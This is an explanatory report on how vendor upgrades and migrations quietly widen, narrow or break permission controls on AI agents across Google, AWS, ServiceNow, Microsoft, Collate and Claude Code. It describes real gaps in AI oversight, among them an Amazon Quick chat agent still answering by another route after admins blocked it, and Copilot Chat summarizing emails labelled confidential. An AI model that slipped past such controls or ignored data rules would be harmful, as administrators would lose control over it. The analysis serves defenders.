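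This evidence covers only the documentation, not Gemini's behavior. Anyone who still has a restricted standard key could settle the question by requesting the list of models with it.

The missing cutoff matters less for the original problem than it may seem, because since June a standard key can access Gemini only if somebody has visibly edited the key's list of allowed services to include it. The old rule still applies to other services. Abbi Labs explains that an unrestricted key works for every service enabled in its project, including those the owner enables later. If Google lets another sensitive service accept standard keys, the same problem could recur.

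### Permission sets that the vendor edits

A credential can gain permissions without any change by the customer if it uses a provider-managed policy. The vendor writes a list of permitted actions and gives it a name, and customers attach it by that name to their employees, programs or agents. The customer's settings contain only the name, so when the vendor edits the list, every employee, program or agent with the policy gets the new permissions, in every customer's account.

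Customers use managed policies because the vendor keeps them up to date, adding the permissions that each new feature needs. AWS tells customers that its services add permissions to managed policies but do not remove them, because removing a permission could break programs that depend on it. If AWS kept strictly to this rule, a managed policy could only widen.

AWS departed from the rule in December 2021, after a change to the policy for its support role. AWS uses this role to look into a customer's account when helping with a problem. The role is meant to show the account's setup, such as the names and settings of its storage, but not the stored data. The change added a permission called s3:GetObject, which lets the holder read files in S3, AWS's storage service. AWS soon withdrew the permission. Customers could not have prevented the change, because only AWS can edit the role's policy.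 There is no public report of anyone using the permission to read a customer's files, so this was another case of possible rather than confirmed access.

In a more recent example involving AI, the basic permission set in Microsoft's Business Central gained the right to create agents but kept its name.

A customer can avoid such changes by copying the vendor's list into its own policy, which the vendor doesn't edit. AWS's support role does not offer this option, and customers who do copy a list have to add permissions for new features themselves. Copying also doesn't prevent new access if the list contains a wildcard. For example, "bedrock:*" permits every action in Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, including actions AWS adds after the customer copies the list. An unrestricted Google key had much the same weakness, since its access came to include Gemini.

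Suppose the online shop saves its settings every night and compares them with the previous night's copy. When the developer enables Gemini, the comparison shows the new service, which the developer intended, and no change in the map key's entry. When a vendor edits a managed policy, the comparison shows nothing, because the policy's name is the same. To catch both changes, the shop would also have to save the current text of each managed policy and work out which services each key can open. Even that would not have revealed Gemini's new rule in June 2026, because the rule was part of Google's software. To see its effect, the shop would have needed to send Gemini a test request with the map key before and after 19 June.

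## What happens to roles and access lists when an agent platform is upgraded?

When a vendor redesigns an agent platform's permissions, it has to decide how to translate each customer's old permissions into the new system. It can keep the access people already have, or remove it until an administrator grants it again. Vendors have done both, sometimes in a single release.

### One permission becomes two

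The simplest role mapping splits one permission in two. NinjaCat, which sells software for marketing reports, used to require the "Data Cloud Access" permission for anyone who worked with its AI agents. Its *New "Agent Access" Permission at User Level* announced a separate permission for agents. To avoid disrupting work, NinjaCat switched the new permission on for every user who already held the data permission and left it off for everyone else. New users also start without it.

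The mapping left everyone's access unchanged on the day of the change, but turning off the old permission now removes less. If the online shop used NinjaCat, its administrator might be in the habit of turning off people's data access to keep them away from agents. After the split, an employee without data access can still use agents and manage the datasets assigned to them. A checklist for employees who change jobs would need a new line. NinjaCat did ask customers to review their users' permissions.

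Customer.io, which sells software for sending marketing messages, introduced two controls for outside AI tools, one over editing live data and one over reading sensitive customer attributes. Both are off by default, so a customer who wants an agent to change a running campaign has to allow it explicitly. Customer.io does not explain in its short notice, *New security and privacy settings for MCP connections*, whether existing connections lost access they had been using, so it is unclear how much disruption this caused.

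### Whose roles a ServiceNow agent uses

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as reports of broken laptops. Each customer works in its own instance, a separate copy of the platform. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes an access list that determines who may start an agent and an agent identity that determines what the agent can do once it is running.

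By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user" and takes on the roles of whoever started it. The builder can instead choose an "AI user", a service identity with fixed roles. ServiceNow offers this option for tasks that need more rights than the person starting them has, so access to such an agent has to be granted with care.

An agent that runs as a dynamic user could inherit far more than its task requires, especially when an administrator starts it. ServiceNow's remedy is role masking, in which the builder lists the roles that the agent may use. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, the result is an intersection:

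agent's roles = roles of the person who started it ∩ roles on the mask

If the online shop ran its support agent on ServiceNow with a mask of Support, Refunds and Inventory, the result would depend on who started it:

| Started by | That person's roles | Agent's roles with the mask | Agent's roles without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Support | Support | Support |
| Supervisor | Support, Refunds, Payroll | Support, Refunds | Support, Refunds, Payroll |
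| Administrator | Support, Refunds, Inventory, Payroll | Support, Refunds, Inventory | Support, Refunds, Inventory, Payroll |

The mask removes Payroll from the supervisor's agent but does not add Inventory, because the supervisor never had that role. The mask makes no difference for the trainee, so a test that used only the trainee's account would give the same result whether the mask worked or not.

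Masks can also apply at several layers. A workflow can call an agent, which can call a skill (a packaged task for an AI model), and each can have its own access list and mask. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* gives the order:

1. The platform checks the workflow's access list against the roles of the person who started it.
2. It applies the workflow's mask to those roles.
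3. It checks the agent's access list against the roles that remain.
4. It applies the agent's mask.
5. It checks the tool's access list against what is left.
6. If the tool is a skill with a mask, it applies that too.

This order can produce refusals that are hard to understand from the settings screen. If the workflow's mask leaves out Refunds and the agent's access list requires it, the supervisor cannot reach the agent through that workflow, even though they have the Refunds role. The platform also refuses to run an agent if the user fails the access list of any attached component, even one the task would not have used.

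An AI user can instead widen an agent's access. If the workflow runs as an AI user with the Support and Refunds roles, an agent that it calls as a dynamic user starts from those two roles instead of the trainee's. A trainee who is allowed to start the workflow could then trigger a refund. If a migration changes the workflow from a dynamic user to an AI user, comparing the trainee's roles before and after would not reveal the change, because those roles stay the same.

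### New and upgraded instances

ServiceNow introduced five new types of access list after customers had already built agents on its platform. The types covered agents, workflows, skills and two kinds of automated process, and ServiceNow set all five to allow access by default. A general wildcard rule applied to any agent without its own list, so existing agents kept working.

ServiceNow later reversed this default for newly activated instances. According to a ServiceNow document updated in September 2026, these instances refuse access to any agent or workflow without its own access list, but administrators of upgraded instances have to opt in to this restriction.

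| Agent or workflow | New instance | Upgraded instance, before opting in |
|---|---|---|
| With its own access list | The list decides | The list decides |
| Without one | Deny | Allow |

The upgrade itself does not widen anyone's access, but it means that two companies can run the same version with the same agents and get different answers to the same request. A company that tests on a new instance and works on an old one might see the platform refuse an unlisted agent in the test and wrongly expect the same refusal in daily use.

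The difference is also easy to overlook in the rules themselves. According to ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration*, the stricter version sets "Security Attribute" to "Never" but leaves "Decision Type" at "Allow If", so an auditor who exported only the decision types from both instances would see the same value in each. ServiceNow displays a warning when an agent has no access list, so an administrator who opens the agent-building screens can find the gap. But it describes the warning as informational for customers who still use the old wildcard rules.

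ServiceNow has treated older security settings in the same way. Its *Security settings properties* lists a check on the types of attached files that is on for new instances and off for upgraded ones. A long-standing customer can therefore have weaker protection than a new one, because the vendor did not want to break anything.

For new AI features, however, ServiceNow chose more disruptive defaults. Starting with Yokohama Patch 11, upgrading turns on certain skills if the customer has never configured them, according to ServiceNow's *Combined Now Assist AI agents release notes*. If the customer had turned one of these skills on and later off again, it stays off. An administrator who had left an unwanted skill alone would therefore find it active after the upgrade. If that skill also lacked an access list, the old wildcard rule would in principle let people use it, but the release notes do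 not establish whether any skill was in that position.

### When the role-masking record is missing

Role masking also has an instance-wide switch, the ServiceNow property identity.agent.role_masking.enabled. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists a default value of true and a fallback value of false for this property. The platform turns masking on when it creates the record, but if the record is missing, masking is off and agents inherit every role of the person who starts them.

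The shop's mask could therefore be set up correctly and still have no effect, because the record that activates masking is missing. A search for instances where the property is set to false would not find this one. ServiceNow tells administrators to check that the record exists and that its value is true.

It is not clear how often the record is missing. ServiceNow released the update that added role masking to its Zurich version on 5 December 2025, according to its *Zurich Patch 4* (2025). ServiceNow's instructions do not make clear whether that upgrade created the record on every existing instance. If it did, the record would be missing only where somebody deleted it or left it out when copying settings. The two values show what would happen if the record were missing, but they are not evidence that any customer lost its masks.

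Other properties are safer by design. ServiceNow's *Disable Adding Default Roles to Skill ACLs* covers a feature that automatically adds roles to the access lists of skills. Its default and fallback values are both false, so deleting the record leaves the feature off. Administrators cannot assume that either pattern holds for another property. In *Updated hardening settings for baseline version 7.0*, ServiceNow added a sentence to one login setting saying that a missing record counts as false, but the sentence uses the term "default value" for what is a fallback value.

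Older agents also need attention even when the property is set correctly. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explained that builders now have to configure role masking and recommended that customers review access to their existing agents. According to ServiceNow's release notes, the agents included with its products also need additional role configuration. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* confirms that an agent with no mask inherits all the roles of the person who starts it.

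That page, which ServiceNow updated in November 2026, also describes a new way of storing masks. Each role is now a separate record in a new table, so different departments can add roles to a shared agent without changing each other's entries. Old masks, which list all their roles in one field, still work. But a company whose nightly export covers only the old field would miss any role added under the new scheme.

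Sharing a mask also has a drawback, because each role a department adds loosens the agent's limits, even when the addition is reasonable. If the finance department adds the Payroll role for its own work, the agent can also use that role when a supervisor who has it starts the agent to answer a customer.

### Administrators who could not get in

An upgrade can also remove access that people need. One administrator upgraded the ServiceNow plugin for AI agents and could no longer open the page for creating and managing the agents, even though the administrator held the general administrator role and both relevant agent roles.

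After opening a support case, the administrator posted the cause. ServiceNow had changed how its licenses covered these features, and a function that checked for a valid license now wrongly returned false. The page's access rule called that function, so the page blocked even administrators who had every necessary role. In terms of the function E, the stored roles were the same but the platform's result was stricter. ServiceNow classed the fault as a known defect.

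The workaround was to set a property that made the platform ignore the license check. This restored access immediately but left an exception in the settings that somebody will have to remember to remove once ServiceNow has fixed the defect. The exception concerned licensing and probably had little effect on security, but an administrator under the same pressure could just as easily bypass a check that protected customer data.

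In another forum thread, *AI Agents are missing after upgrade*, a user reported that "security constraints" had removed 20 rows from a list of agents. Nobody in the thread confirmed the cause, which may have been the same defect, a correct denial of access or something else.

### More people who can deploy agents

Microsoft Purview is a set of tools for protecting company data and investigating its misuse. Its administrators assign people to role groups, which bundle several roles. On 2 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a new role, "Purview Agent Deployment", and planned to add it to nine built-in groups between late February and mid-March. The groups include analysts who handle information protection and insider risk, who could then deploy and manage Purview's agents without involving an administrator.

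As with AWS's managed policies, comparing the groups' names and members before and after the change would not reveal the new permission. Microsoft announced the change several weeks ahead, so administrators who read the message would have known about it. However, the notice expired on 20 April, and an administrator who took over in May would have had to find an archived copy or inspect the groups' contents to learn of the change.

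Microsoft stressed that it had not changed anyone's default access to data, which limits the risk. But it also acknowledged that Purview agents may process existing customer data while they sort alerts, and that more people could now start this work. The permission covers "future agents as released", so analysts will be able to deploy agents that nobody could have evaluated in February.

A customer that still wanted a second person to approve each deployment had to create its own role group without the new role and assign its analysts to it. Presumably it also had to remove them from the built-in group, or they would have kept the permission. Customers that wanted analysts to work independently could keep the default.

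### New names and new identities in Foundry

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications and agents, has had both a harmless migration of roles and a more consequential one. In the harmless one, Microsoft renamed "Azure AI User" to "Foundry User" and gave three other roles similar names, but kept their IDs and core permissions the same. A text comparison would flag every renamed role, although nobody's access had changed.

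Even so, the renaming could break a script that looks up a role by its name, so Microsoft recommends using the role's ID instead. Another role, still named "Azure AI Developer", sounds suitable for Foundry, but Microsoft warns that it applies to a different kind of workspace.

The more important change is to the identity an agent uses to reach other systems. Under Foundry's older publishing model, all unpublished agents in a project shared one identity. When a developer published an agent, Microsoft gave it its own identity, but the shared identity's permissions did not transfer. An agent that could read the shop's order files during development could not read them after publication until somebody granted its new identity access.

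This failure is inconvenient, but it forces the team to decide which permissions this agent needs. The shared identity may have collected permissions for every experiment in the project, and Microsoft warns that a mistake with it could have wider consequences. A support agent, for example, does not need the storage access that somebody once granted for a sales experiment. A team in a hurry might still copy all the old permissions.

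Microsoft has since replaced that model. *Migrate from agent applications to the new agent endpoint and publishing experience* explains that each new agent gets its own identity when a developer creates it, so publishing it no longer changes which permissions apply. Older agents still have the problem. Microsoft does not yet offer a way to upgrade them in place, so developers have to create a new agent from the same definition and grant its permissions again.

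Under the old model, a company could let a business partner call one published agent without giving the partner access to the rest of the project. In the new model, Microsoft tells customers to assign people and programs that call the agent "the appropriate role at the project scope". If the shop did this by giving a delivery company the standard Foundry User role, the delivery company could also build things in the project and could probably reach the shop's other agents. A narrower custom role might avoid this. There is no report of a partner misusing such access, but a customer could widen a partner's access while following the migration guide correctly.

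The old and new agents can also run side by side, each with its own address and identity. Microsoft recommends deleting the old agent after confirming that the new one works. Until then, restrictions on the new agent do not apply to the old one, and anyone who still has access to the old address can keep using it.

Many customers had a deadline for a related migration because Microsoft set 26 August 2026 as the end date for its Assistants API, the interface behind many older agents. Microsoft's *Migrate to the new agents developer experience* offers a tool that converts their code, then lists four checks for developers: the code runs, it creates an agent, the agent replies, and the agent remembers earlier messages. A new agent with far too many permissions could pass all four, because none of them tests whether the platform refuses a request it should refuse, such as the trainee trying to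 issue a refund.

### Collate's disabled agents and public dashboards

Collate, which makes software that helps companies catalog their data, announced version 2.0 on 9 June (Collate, 2026). The upgrade converts each of three older agents into a new kind of automation and deletes the originals. The older agents wrote documentation, ranked data by importance and checked its quality.

Collate's *AI Agents & Automations* warns customers that the converted agents arrive disabled and without a schedule. The migration keeps the filter for which data each agent works on, and adds "(migrated)" to the agent's name so administrators can find it. Somebody then has to review the filter, choose a schedule and switch the agent on before it can run unattended.

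The migration does not carry over everything. Collate deletes the old agents' service accounts, so any other program that used one of their access tokens stops working. Notifications to Slack, a workplace chat service, are lost if the customer set them up with the older type of link. An administrator could review the filter, switch the agent on and not notice that it no longer notifies anyone about its work. Collate warns about this, but a dedicated step on the settings screen would be harder to miss.

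In the same release, Collate made the opposite choice for dashboards, which are pages of charts about a company's data. Version 1.13 let owners mark a dashboard as private, shared or public but never enforced the setting, so anyone with general viewing rights could open any dashboard. Version 2.0 enforces the setting, but the upgrade sets every existing dashboard to public so that people who used them don't lose access. Collate calls this "deliberately permissive" and asks owners to restrict their dashboards afterward.

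The upgrade to 2.0 preserved what people could open but overwrote what owners had chosen. An owner who had marked a dashboard private in 1.13 would find it marked public in 2.0. The new label is accurate, since the dashboard had never really been private. But the owner has to remember the earlier choice and make it again, and according to Collate's *Breaking Changes*, there is no automated way to return to the previous version.

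In version 1.13, a user could read somebody else's chart by adding it to their own dashboard. Version 2.0 prevents this, but the upgrade gives each dashboard its own copy of any chart that was on several dashboards. If a colleague had read a chart this way, their dashboard would presumably keep its copy, which the chart's owner may never have wanted them to see.

### Preserving access or resetting it

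Vendors have good reasons to preserve access. They usually can't tell which permissions a customer still needs, and an agent that stops may have been doing important work. If Collate's quality agent is off for a month, errors in the data may go unnoticed. A security agent that stops sorting alerts could leave a company less safe than an agent with slightly too many permissions would. Resetting permissions can also lead to hasty repairs, as when Salesforce's customers rebuilt their profiles by hand in 2019. People who need to get back to work tend to grant whatever permissions clear the error.

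The argument for resetting is that much of the existing access was never granted deliberately. A NinjaCat customer may have given an employee the data permission for reports without intending to give them access to agents too. Switching on the new agent permission for that employee would keep the unintended access in place.

A rough calculation shows why vendors may lean toward preserving access even when resetting would be better for the customer. If 200 people at a company hold a permission and 30 of them use it for agents, preserving access leaves 170 unnecessary permissions, and resetting it interrupts 30 people. The vendor would hear from up to 30 annoyed users after a reset and perhaps from nobody otherwise. If *h* is the average expected harm from one unnecessary permission and *d* is the average cost of one interruption, resetting is the cheaper choice when

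170 × h > 30 × d

or when *h* is more than about 18 percent of *d*. Nobody seems to have measured either value. For an agent that can only read public product descriptions, *h* is probably close to zero. It could be much larger for one that issues refunds overnight.

It therefore seems reasonable to reset agents that act unattended and to be more willing to preserve what people can read, which is roughly what Collate did. Private dashboards are an exception. Enforcing their owners' stored settings would have been better if the owners had chosen them deliberately, but some might have been defaults the software had written without asking. A vendor that records whether a person or the product set each value could preserve the values people chose and ask about the rest.

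Another compromise is to rely on usage records. NinjaCat could have switched on its new permission only for people who had used an agent in the past 90 days, and let the others request it. In the example above, most of the 30 users would have noticed no change, and most of the 170 unnecessary permissions would not have been granted. The drawback is that some people need an agent only rarely. An accountant who uses one only to prepare the annual report would lose access and might discover this on the day the report was due.

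## Can an oversight setting stay on and stop working?

For a time, Collate let owners mark dashboards as private but didn't enforce the choice. Settings that limit AI agents can fail in the same way, or they can keep working but cover fewer agents than before. Either way, the administrator sees the same saved value on the settings screen.

Suppose the online shop has turned off AI agents for its whole staff. For version *v* of the platform, let D(v) be the set of requests that the vendor says this setting blocks, and B(v) the set that the platform blocks in practice. The vendor narrows the setting if it removes requests from D:

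D(v′) ⊂ D(v)

This could happen if the vendor decided that one of its agents no longer counted as an agent. The setting would still match the vendor's description, but the description would have changed. Enforcement fails if the platform allows a request that the vendor says it blocks:

r ∈ D(v), but r ∉ B(v)

An attentive administrator can find a narrowed setting by reading the vendor's notices and documentation. These are little help in finding an enforcement failure, because the vendor often doesn't know about it either. To find one, somebody has to try a request that the platform should refuse.

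### Researcher and Analyst

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and companies can add agents to it. In early 2025, an administrator could turn agents off for everyone or limit them to chosen users. Practical 365's *Microsoft Launches Copilot Agents Without Lifecycle Support* explains that accounts blocked this way could not access agents. Some organizations had turned agents off entirely until they were confident they could manage them.

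Microsoft then released two of its own agents to people with a Copilot license, starting on 30 May 2025, according to its *Researcher and Analyst moving to General Availability*. Researcher answers complex questions by searching a person's work data and the web, which can take up to 45 minutes. Analyst analyzes data.

On 12 November 2025, Microsoft announced that Researcher and Analyst would stay available to every licensed user, even where an administrator had turned agents off for some or all of them. The rollout began on 15 December, so customers had 33 days' notice. In *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), Microsoft said the change "reflects customer feedback" and ensures uninterrupted access to "foundational productivity tools", but it did not describe the feedback. Perhaps some companies had turned agents off to block the ones their own staff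 were building, and then found they had also lost two Microsoft tools they were paying for. A company that didn't want any agent searching its mail would have wanted both tools to stay off.

Microsoft revised the notice on 4 December, 11 days before the rollout. It had first written that people could still reach the two agents through the Tools menu and by typing an @mention in the chat, but the revised version kept only the Tools menu. According to Ferreira, who republished the notice under the same title, Microsoft advised administrators to review who could access agents, tell their help desks and update internal documents. Microsoft identified no compliance considerations in the notice.

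A separate control still worked. An administrator could block Researcher or Analyst individually, but only for the whole organization. Suppose the shop has 30 employees with Copilot licenses and had limited agents to five of them for a trial. If the general setting alone determined access before the change, the number of people who could use Researcher would be:

| Setting for agents | Before the change | After the change |
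|---|---|---|
| All users | 30 | 30 |
| Specific users (the five in the trial) | 5 | 30 |
| No users | 0 | 30 |
| Any of these, with Researcher blocked | 0 | 0 |

After the change, the shop can no longer give Researcher to five people and withhold it from the other 25 without removing those 25 people's Copilot licenses, which would also take away the rest of the assistant. Microsoft confirms that the panel for choosing users is disabled for these two agents.

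Topedia's *Explained for Copilot Agents* (2026), a post by the Microsoft 365 engineer Tobias Asböck, reports that administrators could assign users and groups to both agents in June and July 2025. Those assignments may still be visible, but nobody can change them. Asböck assumed for several months that this was a bug, until Microsoft's support staff explained that it was intended. An administrator could easily mistake such a list for a limit on access, although every licensed user can open the agent.

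Microsoft's documentation makes the same mistake easy. On its agent settings page, Microsoft says "No users" means that no users in the organization can access agents, and mentions no exception. On a different page, it excepts Researcher and Analyst, which "will not fall under any agent-related settings", but says in the same sentence that they abide by all its governance capabilities for agents. The settings page also has a "No users" option for sharing agents, which still lets people share with specific individuals.

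This change was a migration in the broad sense, since Microsoft moved two agents from one product category to another. Nothing malfunctioned, and an administrator who read the notice knew about the change a month ahead. But the notice expired on 14 February 2026, so a new administrator could miss it as easily as the Purview notice.

There is no public count of people who used either agent against their employer's wishes, and a company might struggle to find out whether its own staff had done so. Microsoft says in one FAQ answer that administrators have no report on the use of Researcher, and in another that they can see how often people use it but not what they ask.

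### A growing list of exceptions

In June 2026, Planner became the third agent whose availability Microsoft controls itself, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-installed Core Agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). For these agents, Microsoft hides the manual availability policies and explains on screen that "they have no effect". That is more honest than continuing to show a setting that does nothing, but it doesn't help an administrator who wants to limit the agent to one department.

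It is hard to predict which agents will join the list next. Microsoft's support staff told Asböck that the company decides when an agent becomes generally available, but two other agents, Learning and Surveys, had reached that stage without joining the list. It is also unclear whether Planner stays available when an administrator turns off agents in general. Microsoft's November 2025 notice covered only Researcher and Analyst, and Asböck describes the availability controls for individual agents.

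The fourth agent, added in July 2026, helps administrators run Microsoft 365. It can assign licenses, change Copilot's settings and deploy or block other agents. Topedia's *The Microsoft 365 Admin Agent is now a Microsoft-managed agent* (2026) reports that everyone with one of Microsoft's built-in administrator roles gets it by default, even without a Copilot license. The agent works within the administrator's existing roles and needs explicit confirmation before it changes anything, so it formally adds no rights. In Asböck's test, it tried for ten minutes to update a phone number and failed.

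The audit log may be the bigger concern because it records these actions under the administrator's account, not the agent's. If somebody at the shop blocked the wrong agent, an investigator could not tell from that entry whether the administrator had clicked the button or approved a suggestion.

### Reports of a block that had no effect

In August 2025, several websites reported that a Copilot setting for blocking agents had failed. Digital Watch's *Copilot policy flaw allows unauthorized access to AI agents* describes a policy, "NoUsersCanAccessAgent", that Microsoft's software did not enforce. People could still install some agents despite a global restriction, and administrators had to block agents one at a time with typed commands. The article doesn't name an affected company, a researcher or a document from Microsoft. Hi-Network's repost under the same title (2025) is dated 26 August.

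*Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Let Any Users Access AI Agents*, an alert from the incident-response team of Nigeria's telecoms regulator (NCC-CSIRT), connects the problem to Microsoft's release of 107 agents in May 2025. The alert only summarizes a news item, so it is not independent confirmation from a public body.

Joshua Berkowitz's early September blog post, *Microsoft Copilot Agent Policy Flaw*, reports that administrators' policies applied to Microsoft's management interface but not to Microsoft Graph, a general interface through which programs reach a company's data, so any employee could list the company's agents and send them prompts. Berkowitz, who cites the security news site GBHackers, writes that Microsoft patched the flaw by August and notified customers.

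These could be two separate flaws or two garbled accounts of one. The outcomes conflict, since in one account administrators had to work around the problem themselves and in the other Microsoft fixed it. None of the reports cites a Microsoft notice number, and Microsoft does not seem to have published its own account of either problem. That is odd if it notified customers, because independent websites archive many of its notices, including the one about Researcher and Analyst.

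Some of the confusion may come from documented behavior. Microsoft says that when an administrator disallows its agents, users can still see them but cannot install them. An administrator who saw these agents in the store might conclude that the block had failed. But this would not explain reports that people could install agents. Without a Microsoft notice or a documented test, the cause remains unclear, and the reports are weak evidence that the setting failed at all.

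### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Microsoft did confirm a later failure. Companies can label an email as confidential and write a data-loss-prevention rule that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized some of these emails anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the fault was discovered on 21 January and affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not the inbox.

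Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how the rule should work. After Microsoft's fix had reached the author's organization, the author asked Copilot Chat about a fictitious project mentioned in a labeled email. Copilot Chat replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. Microsoft's advisory listed the organization as affected, but the author, a specialist in this software, had noticed nothing until a reader mentioned the problem.

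Microsoft was rolling out the fix by 10 February. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft as saying the fault had not given anyone access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Microsoft added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", although Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

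The statement is probably accurate about people, since someone who wrote an email can read it without Copilot's help. But the companies' rule was about Copilot, and Copilot broke it. The policies were intact only in that the stored configuration had not changed. Suppose the shop's owner has a labeled draft about dismissing an employee and asks Copilot to summarize the week's correspondence. The summary might mention the dismissal without carrying the label, and the owner might paste it into a message to the whole team. There is no report of this happening.

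This failure occurred in ordinary use. Microsoft's advisory acknowledged that Copilot was processing users' labeled emails incorrectly. There is no public figure for how many emails or companies were involved, and no evidence that an outsider read any of the emails.

Whether an update caused the fault is less certain. CPO Magazine notes that nobody has established when the summaries began, and that Microsoft had been extending Copilot Chat to business customers since September 2025. If the rule once covered all folders and then stopped doing so, the fault was a silent change from E(c, v) to E(c, v′). If the rule never covered sent messages and drafts, the fault was a defect in a new feature. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* quotes Harry Mylonas, an AWS governance architect, who argued that a customer's security "is only as strong as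 the provider's latest code push". That fits a fault introduced by an update, but Microsoft's statement doesn't rule out either explanation.

A company that tested its rule on a labeled message in the inbox would have received the correct refusal and stopped looking. To find the failure, it would have had to test each folder separately.

Microsoft has since announced that Copilot will show users a consistent message whenever a rule has kept it from using some content, so they can tell a blocked answer from an incomplete one. They still won't get a warning when a rule fails, because no content has been blocked to trigger the message.

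### Amazon Quick

The clearest case of a setting that the platform displayed but did not enforce comes from AWS. On 9 October 2025, AWS turned QuickSight, its tool for charts and business reports, into Quick Suite, which it now calls Amazon Quick, and added AI agents for chat, research and automation. Existing customers received these features and had to turn them off if they didn't want them. AWS's *Automate governance of Amazon Quick Suite features using custom permissions* included a ready-made script for this.

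AWS creates a default chat agent as soon as a company activates Quick. Administrators could restrict this agent only with custom permissions, which are profiles that remove features from a person, a role or the whole account. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) explains that AWS's general system for access rules, used for most of its other services, had no effect on these agents. Companies therefore could not add a second barrier in case custom permissions failed.

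AWS told administrators in *Establishing enterprise governance in Amazon Quick using custom permissions* that restricting chat agents would block the default assistant, hide the chat window and disable chat "at the system level".

In early March 2026 the security company Fog Security found that this was not true. It had denied all chat-agent features across an entire Quick account. The interface hid the chat from an ordinary user, as promised, but the server did not check the permission, so the agent still answered a test question that the same user sent by another route.

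This showed that an employee could use an agent the company had turned off, but not that the agent would reveal data the employee was not supposed to see. Fog Security also found no way into another customer's account. Most employees would never have noticed the gap because the chat was missing from their screens.

To check the restriction, AWS told administrators to confirm either on the home page that the new AI features were off or in the account settings that the profile was in place. Both checks would have passed during the fault, because the profile was correct and the interface applied it.

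Fog Security reported the flaw on 4 March. AWS deployed a fix to the first regions on 11 March and to the rest on 12 March. Since then, the server has refused such requests. AWS rated the severity as "none", did not notify customers and published no security advisory.

Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security, told Help Net Security that AWS should have informed customers because administrators "could not reliably enforce restrictions on AI agent usage". Kao compared AWS's position to saying that a door is locked when it is only closed. On 13 May, AWS replied through the same outlet that it had addressed the issue in March, that "no customer data was at risk" and that customers did not need to do anything.

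The rating makes some sense if severity means the risk that an outsider will reach a customer's data. But AWS did not explain how it ruled out a risk to data. It may have searched its logs, or reasoned that the agent shows people only what they can already open. A company that had turned off AI chat to satisfy a regulator or a contract has a different problem. If it told an auditor in February that its employees could not use the agent, it was wrong and had no way of knowing. AWS could have corrected that mistake with one email, so Kao's objection seems stronger than AWS's reply.

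The move from QuickSight to Quick Suite contributed to the problem by bringing the agents into existing accounts and making the new restriction necessary. But the missing check looks like an ordinary defect in a new feature, because there is no sign that the server ever performed it and then stopped. AWS has not published a start date for the gap, but if the check was missing from the first day, the gap lasted 154 days, from 9 October to 12 March. There is no public evidence that anyone besides Fog Security used it.

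### Denying new features by default

On 19 August 2026, AWS added an option that lets administrators restrict the whole category of AI capabilities in a Quick profile. Quick then denies each new capability at launch until the administrator allows it. Previously, every new AI capability was available to all users on release, which is how the agents had arrived, and administrators could react only afterward, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions* (2026). Every Quick customer has to opt in to the restriction, unlike ServiceNow's stricter rule for new instances.

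Restricting the category also restricts the AI capabilities people already use. If the shop's staff rely on a chat agent for weekly sales figures, the administrator has to allow chat agents explicitly, or the staff will stop getting those figures.

The option also has gaps that are easy to miss. Quick looks for a profile assigned to the user, then one for the user's role, then one for the account, and applies only the first it finds. AWS's *Custom permissions* warns that a user with a personal profile that allows new features by default "is not subject to" a stricter profile for the account. Suppose the shop gave one analyst a personal profile in 2025 to stop the analyst from exporting data, and applies the new option to the whole account in 2026:

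| Person | Profile that applies | Next new AI feature |
|---|---|---|
| Most employees | Account: deny by default | Denied |
| The analyst | Personal: no exports | Allowed |

The shop wrote the personal profile to limit the analyst more than everyone else, but it now gives the analyst access to every new AI feature that nobody at the shop has reviewed. An administrator can find this with a tool in Quick that shows which profile applies to a given person, but only if they think to check the analyst.

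Many of Quick's capabilities have a parent entry, such as "Flows", and several child entries. Denying the parent denies all its children. If an administrator still allows one of them, Quick accepts the setting without an error but keeps the feature blocked. The parent can also control functions that have no entry of their own, and denying every child does not deny the parent, so an administrator who denies only the children may leave part of the feature available. Denying the right to share chat agents doesn't withdraw agents that people have already shared.

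AWS decides which capabilities belong to the AI category. The category includes chat agents, research and knowledge bases, but not creating an ordinary data source. If AWS released a feature that used AI but put it in another category, deny by default would not block it.

The option would not have closed the gap that Fog Security found, either. The administrator in that test had already denied chat agents explicitly, but the server did not enforce the denial. A denial that Quick applies automatically at launch depends on the same kind of server check, which AWS now has to build into every new AI feature before releasing it.

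## How do updates to coding agents change what needs human approval?

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on a developer's computer. One command can delete a folder or publish unfinished code, so these agents traditionally ask a person first. The settings that control when they ask are mostly text files on each machine, and vendors often change how their programs read them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic listed changes to its agent, Claude Code, on most weekdays.

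### How a coding agent decides whether to ask

Claude Code first compares a command with three lists of rules. Deny rules block it, ask rules prompt the developer, and allow rules let it run. Anthropic documents that the program checks the lists in that order and stops at the first match, so even a specific allow rule cannot override a deny rule. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before running most commands that could change something. In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews the command instead.

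Suppose a developer at the online shop uses Claude Code to maintain the website and has written one rule of each kind:

| Command | Matching rule | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| git push (publish code) | deny | deny | deny |
| git commit (record a change) | ask | ask | ask |
| npm test (run the tests) | allow | allow | allow |
| python update_prices.py | none | ask | classifier decides |

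A sandbox is a separate limit that uses the operating system to restrict which files and network addresses a running command can reach. Turning it on can remove approval prompts, because Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without asking, even if the developer has a general rule to ask before every shell command. A narrower rule, such as the one for git commit, still triggers a prompt.

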